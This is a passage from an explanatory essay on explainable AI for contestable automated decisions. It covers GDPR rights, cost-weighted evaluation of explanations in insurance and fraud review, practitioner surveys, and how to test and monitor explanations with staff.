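Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. Case workers who understand the law and the model would help them choose what to ask. The limit is necessary because answers to many questions could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is reasonable.

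### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Incorrect data are the simplest grounds for overturning a refusal. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about her debts might reveal the mistake, but the bank could just as easily send her one about something else. Showing her the data on file would be simpler and more reliable. The Court of Justice confirmed that people in the EU have a separate right to check that their data are correct.

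Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test corrected data on the model. If one of the first applicant's two missed payments belonged to someone else, she would qualify for the loan under the bank's scorecard once the record was corrected, and the bank could defend its refusal only by questioning its own model.

A second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models by the same process, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. Of these, 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this as a general lower bound:

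Pr(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The disagreement among the models shows that her refusal depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to review it. It does not prove that the refusal was a mistake, or even that the chance of a mistake is at least 30%, because the 30 models that would have approved her may be wrong.

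The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its wrong decisions on average. That is true if the cutoff is 50%, but it can fail at other cutoffs. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 15% risk of default, and the bank lends to anyone below 20%. It lends to all 100, and about 15 default. If new evidence had shown before the loans were made that half had a 5% risk and half had a 25% risk, the bank would have refused the riskier half, most of whom would have repaid. Its wrong decisions would have risen from about 15 to 40. The bank might still have lost less money, because a default usually costs it more than a missed customer.

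Explanations can help people work out which extra evidence to provide. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that this is because he is vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diagnosis is relevant, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He would need some medical knowledge to realise this, which is one reason for providing case workers.

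Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view supports letting people submit new facts, and the Court of Justice's suggestion that a company could explain how different data would change the result is close to letting people test alternatives. The argument for revealing disagreement between models is weaker, because the company might have to train many models it doesn't use. Freiesleben and colleagues also say that common explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply. The Court was more permissive, accepting that information about the effect of different data could be enough to explain a credit profile.

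### Does anyone have to test the explanation?

None of these laws or guidelines expressly requires a company to test its explanations on the people who receive them. But the EU rules set standards that depend on what the reader understands. A credit explanation must be "comprehensible", and under the GDPR it must let the person understand the decision well enough to contest it. European data protection authorities suggest user panels or readability tests for companies unsure whether people will understand their information. In the United States, a lender that gives accurate reasons can comply even if the applicant misunderstands what she should do next.

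A bank could test whether people can contest a decision, which an ordinary readability test would not show. It could give volunteers letters about invented refusals, some of which rely on an incorrect debt figure. It could then count how many people notice the error and ask for a review, and how many challenge a correct refusal.

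## Deciding what an explanation is worth to a business

When the law doesn't require an explanation, a company has to decide whether one is worth paying for. Measuring accuracy in trials isn't enough to decide this, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of what it costs the company.

### When accuracy and cost disagree

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI to recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim. Of 1,000 claims, the AI is right on 850 and wrong on 150. The insurer loses €100 each time staff reject correct advice and €400 each time they accept wrong advice.

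| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Right decisions | 83.75% | 85.1% |
| Cost of rejecting right advice | 42.5 × €100 = €4,250 | 17 × €100 = €1,700 |
| Cost of accepting wrong advice | 120 × €400 = €48,000 | 132 × €400 = €52,800 |
| Total cost of errors | €52,250 | €54,500 |

The explanations prevent 25.5 rejections of right advice but cause 12 acceptances of wrong advice. Accuracy rises, but the insurer loses another €2,250 because accepting wrong advice costs more. At the AI's current accuracy, the explanations would save money only if accepting wrong advice cost less than 25.5 / 12 = 2.125 times as much as rejecting right advice, or less than €212.50. They would also save money if the AI were right on more than about 91% of claims and staff kept accepting advice at the same rates.

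### Fraud analysts scored in money

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested explanations at an online retailer, where the two kinds of mistake have similarly unequal costs. The retailer's model approves or declines most purchases automatically and sends doubtful ones to fraud analysts. Three of these analysts reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

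The researchers measured *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

An approved fraud counts for three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate customer costs less because the customer may pay another way. The denominator includes a 4 because each legitimate purchase is counted once for its own value and three more times for future business.

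| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and AI score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

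The AI score made analysts faster and more accurate, but the change in regret was too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts who saw the score blocked fewer legitimate purchases but still missed about half of the frauds, and a missed fraud costs more than a blocked purchase.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret, and they slowed the analysts down. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, as in the insurance example, though these differences could be due to chance. Analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with only the score.

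*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported that explanations improved accuracy. Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in the later one, and the researchers ignored the purchases' value. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that such design choices can reverse a study's findings. Their own experiment had only three participants, who went through the explanation conditions one after another, so practice may have affected the results.

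### The most an explanation could add

A trial that finds no benefit leaves open whether the explanation was poor or the task left little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal user could do. A company first specifies four things:

- the actions *a* that the user can choose, such as accepting or rejecting the AI's advice
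- the unknown fact *s* that determines which action is right, such as whether the advice is correct
- the payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) of each action in each case
- the information *V* that the user has when deciding

The ideal user knows how often each fact occurs with each piece of information, and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. This user's average result is

*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ]

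An ideal user who knows only the overall frequencies has to treat every case alike, and gets

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

If *X* is everything in the case file, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) is the most that information about individual cases can be worth. The researchers call this difference the *theoretic value of explanation*, although it doesn't depend on any particular explanation. They prove that an explanation computed from the file and the AI's output adds nothing for the ideal user, who already makes perfect use of both. An explanation can therefore help real staff only by getting them to use information they would otherwise miss or misjudge. The proof assumes the user can see everything the model sees. If the insurer's model also reads a customer's claims with other companies, which staff can't see, an explanation that mentions those claims could help even an ideal user.

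In the insurance example, suppose the only useful warning sign is a blurred photograph of the damage. The photograph is blurred in 100 of the 150 claims the AI gets wrong and in 50 of the 850 it gets right. An ideal user who knew only the overall frequencies would accept all the advice, which costs 150 × €400 = €60,000. One who looked at the photographs would reject the advice whenever the photograph was blurred, and so would reject right advice 50 times and accept wrong advice 50 times, at a cost of €25,000.

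Two more measures compare real staff with these ideal users. The first, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*), estimates the value in the file that staff decisions made without explanations, *H*, don't yet capture. In this case, an ideal user who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them, so *R*(*H*) is the staff's own result. The second is *B*₁ − *B*₀, where *B*₁ and *B*₀ are the average payoffs of real staff with and without explanations.

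| Measure | Formula | Value per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | €60 − €25 = €35 |
| Value that staff don't yet capture | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) | €52.25 − €25 = €27.25 |
| Value in real use | *B*₁ − *B*₀ | €52.25 − €54.50 = −€2.25 |

The task leaves plenty to gain, but these explanations make staff worse at it. The insurer should therefore change the explanation or try something else before it gives up on helping its staff. For example, it could tell them when to reject the AI's advice. Accepting the advice is cheaper only if

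400 × Pr(advice is wrong) < 100 × Pr(advice is right)

which means that staff should reject any advice with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Staff who think both mistakes are equally bad would wait until that chance passed 50%. A reliable estimate of the chance for each claim might help them more than a list of reasons. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates as explainable AI.

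### Two review-reading tasks

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot of room for improvement. Heatmaps over the text raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8.

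In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information that people's own decisions lacked. Four kinds of explanation changed average accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. That is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known, and a prediction made in advance would be more convincing.

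The calculation can show that people have room to improve, but not whether the explanation's content made them improve. In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), nearly as much as the real heatmaps.

A company can also use these measures to design explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to highlight the features that give an AI's prediction information missing from people's own judgements. In an online experiment, AI help reduced people's errors more when they saw the adapted scores alongside ordinary SHAP than with ordinary SHAP alone. The participants were crowd workers, so an employer would still need to test the method on its own staff.

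### How practitioners choose explanations

Few practitioners seem to choose explanations by calculating what they are worth. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Used attribution scores | 70.6% | 24 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
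| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% | 10 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 15 |

The 24 people who used attribution named 16 different methods between them. Eight of the 34 people had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

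These percentages are rough. With only 34 people, the 44.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 points even if the sample were random. It wasn't, and the researchers warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Only 17.6% worked in industry, while 70.6% were academics, so the survey is weak evidence about what companies do.

Companies also have to choose how an explanation looks. *Designing effective explainable AI* (2026) describes a study in which three underwriters at a business lender and three fraud-detection consultants at a car insurer compared 39 designs of four kinds: attribution charts, counterfactuals, similar past cases and rules. At both companies, people tended to prefer designs they found easy to use (correlations of 0.50 and 0.51). The insurer's consultants also tended to prefer concise designs (0.56). Preference was less strongly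 correlated with ratings of how useful or trustworthy a design was (0.20 to 0.30).

The researchers then showed the designs to two consultants who build explanation tools, a compliance officer and a developer. This group wanted fuller explanations, such as whole decision trees, while the underwriters and fraud consultants preferred a few short rules. The group also noticed that some designs highlighted only the factors that increased risk, and worried that staff would accept refusals too readily without seeing what counted in the customer's favour.

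With six users, the study can suggest designs to try but can't establish what staff in finance generally prefer. It also measured opinions rather than decisions, and those opinions weren't always consistent. In 8 of 12 choices, a consultant at the insurer favoured a design other than the one they had given the best total score.

A company could do better by testing an explanation in four steps. The costs below are for the invented insurer, assuming it handles 50,000 claims a year and pays €40 an hour for staff time. If explanations lost it €2.25 per claim, they would cost it €112,500 a year.

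### Step 1: define the decision

The insurer writes down who will use the explanation, what they can do, what they can see and what each mistake costs. It then uses past claims to estimate the most that staff could gain from the explanation. This might take a claims manager and a data analyst a week or two. If the estimate is €1 per claim, the insurer can stop here.

The estimate of the ideal user's result can easily be too high. Nearly every claim file is unique, so a program that has seen the outcomes can appear to predict each one perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases and check the result on cases they held back. They also check whether the staff's decisions add information beyond what is in the file. If they do, staff probably know something the file doesn't contain, such as how a customer sounded on the phone, and the estimate has to include it.

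The costs of mistakes may be uncertain too. The insurer can repeat the calculation, assuming that accepting wrong advice costs €200, €400 or €800. At €200, the explanations would save €150 per 1,000 claims, so the insurer needs a good estimate of this cost before it decides.

This step leaves out any value that has no price. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog imagined an AI that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might choose physics in protest. They would do worse by the AI's measure, but they might still be glad to know the reason.

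### Step 2: check faithfulness

The insurer next checks whether the explanations accurately describe its model. The right check depends on the type of explanation. If the explanation is that a higher repair bill would have led to a refusal, the insurer can raise the bill and run the model again. If the explanation is a ranking of the inputs, the insurer can rerun the software and see whether the ranking changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that common faithfulness tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. A vendor's claim that its software is "faithful" is therefore of little use unless the vendor names the test.

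This step mostly requires computing time and a few days of an analyst's work. BMW's explanations could take 25 seconds each. At that rate, explaining 1,000 claims would take about seven hours on one machine, and running each ten times would take about three days. The insurer must also be able to run the model, which may require the vendor's cooperation.

A faithfulness check can't show what staff will do with an explanation, but skipping it would be risky because false explanations might do well in the next step.

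### Step 3: test with actual staff

The insurer now compares staff who see only the AI's advice with staff who also see explanations, and counts the cost of their mistakes. It should use the normal mix of claims and let staff work as they usually can, including asking a senior colleague.

The test has to be large because the expensive mistakes are uncommon. The insurer needs about 325 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 80% to 88% with the usual two-sided test. The AI is wrong on 15% of claims, so each group needs about 2,170 claims. At five minutes a claim, the two groups would take around 360 hours and cost about €14,400. This is a low estimate because one person's decisions tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. Adding a third group with placebo explanations would increase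 the cost by half.

Before it pays for this, a company can narrow down the options with SimEvals, a method that uses simulated users to pick out promising explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (2023) tried it on the fraud analysts' task because researchers had rarely checked it on real work. Simulation might rule out an explanation that contains nothing useful, but a company can't rely on it to show whether a busy person will read an explanation.

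Asking staff what they want is also cheap, and the answers may be surprising. Haas and colleagues expected BMW's staff to prefer rules, since they already used a rule-based system. They preferred ranked features instead, possibly because the old rules had grown too complicated over a decade. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they wanted to know how the highlighted features matched their company's past decisions.

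A test lasting a few weeks will miss slower changes in how staff use the explanations. It will also include few rare claims, such as those from a flood that damages thousands of cars at once.

### Step 4: monitor overrides

After launch, the insurer records the AI's advice, the explanation and the final decision for each claim. Haas and colleagues recommend such monitoring to detect staff who almost always follow the AI or almost always reject it. Recording decisions costs little once the software is in place, but it is easy to misinterpret how often staff override the AI.

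| Per 1,000 claims | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 72.5 | 35 |
| Overrides that were right | 30 | 18 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 41% | 51% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 120 | 132 |

Staff were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes, but a manager who looked only at overrides would think they were improving, because they overruled the AI half as often and were right more often when they did. The insurer therefore also has to check the advice that staff accepted.

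The insurer could have a senior assessor decide 200 random claims a month without seeing the AI's advice. At 15 minutes each, this would cost €2,000 a month. The AI's advice would be wrong on only about 30 of those claims, so the insurer would need nearly a year to detect a rise in overreliance from 80% to 88%. The assessor can also be wrong, and some frauds will fool everyone.

Monitoring also can't show what caused a change, because the claims, the staff and the model may all have changed since launch. The insurer can reduce this problem by continuing to hide explanations on a random tenth of claims. But staff may apply what they have learned from explanations to those claims too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.
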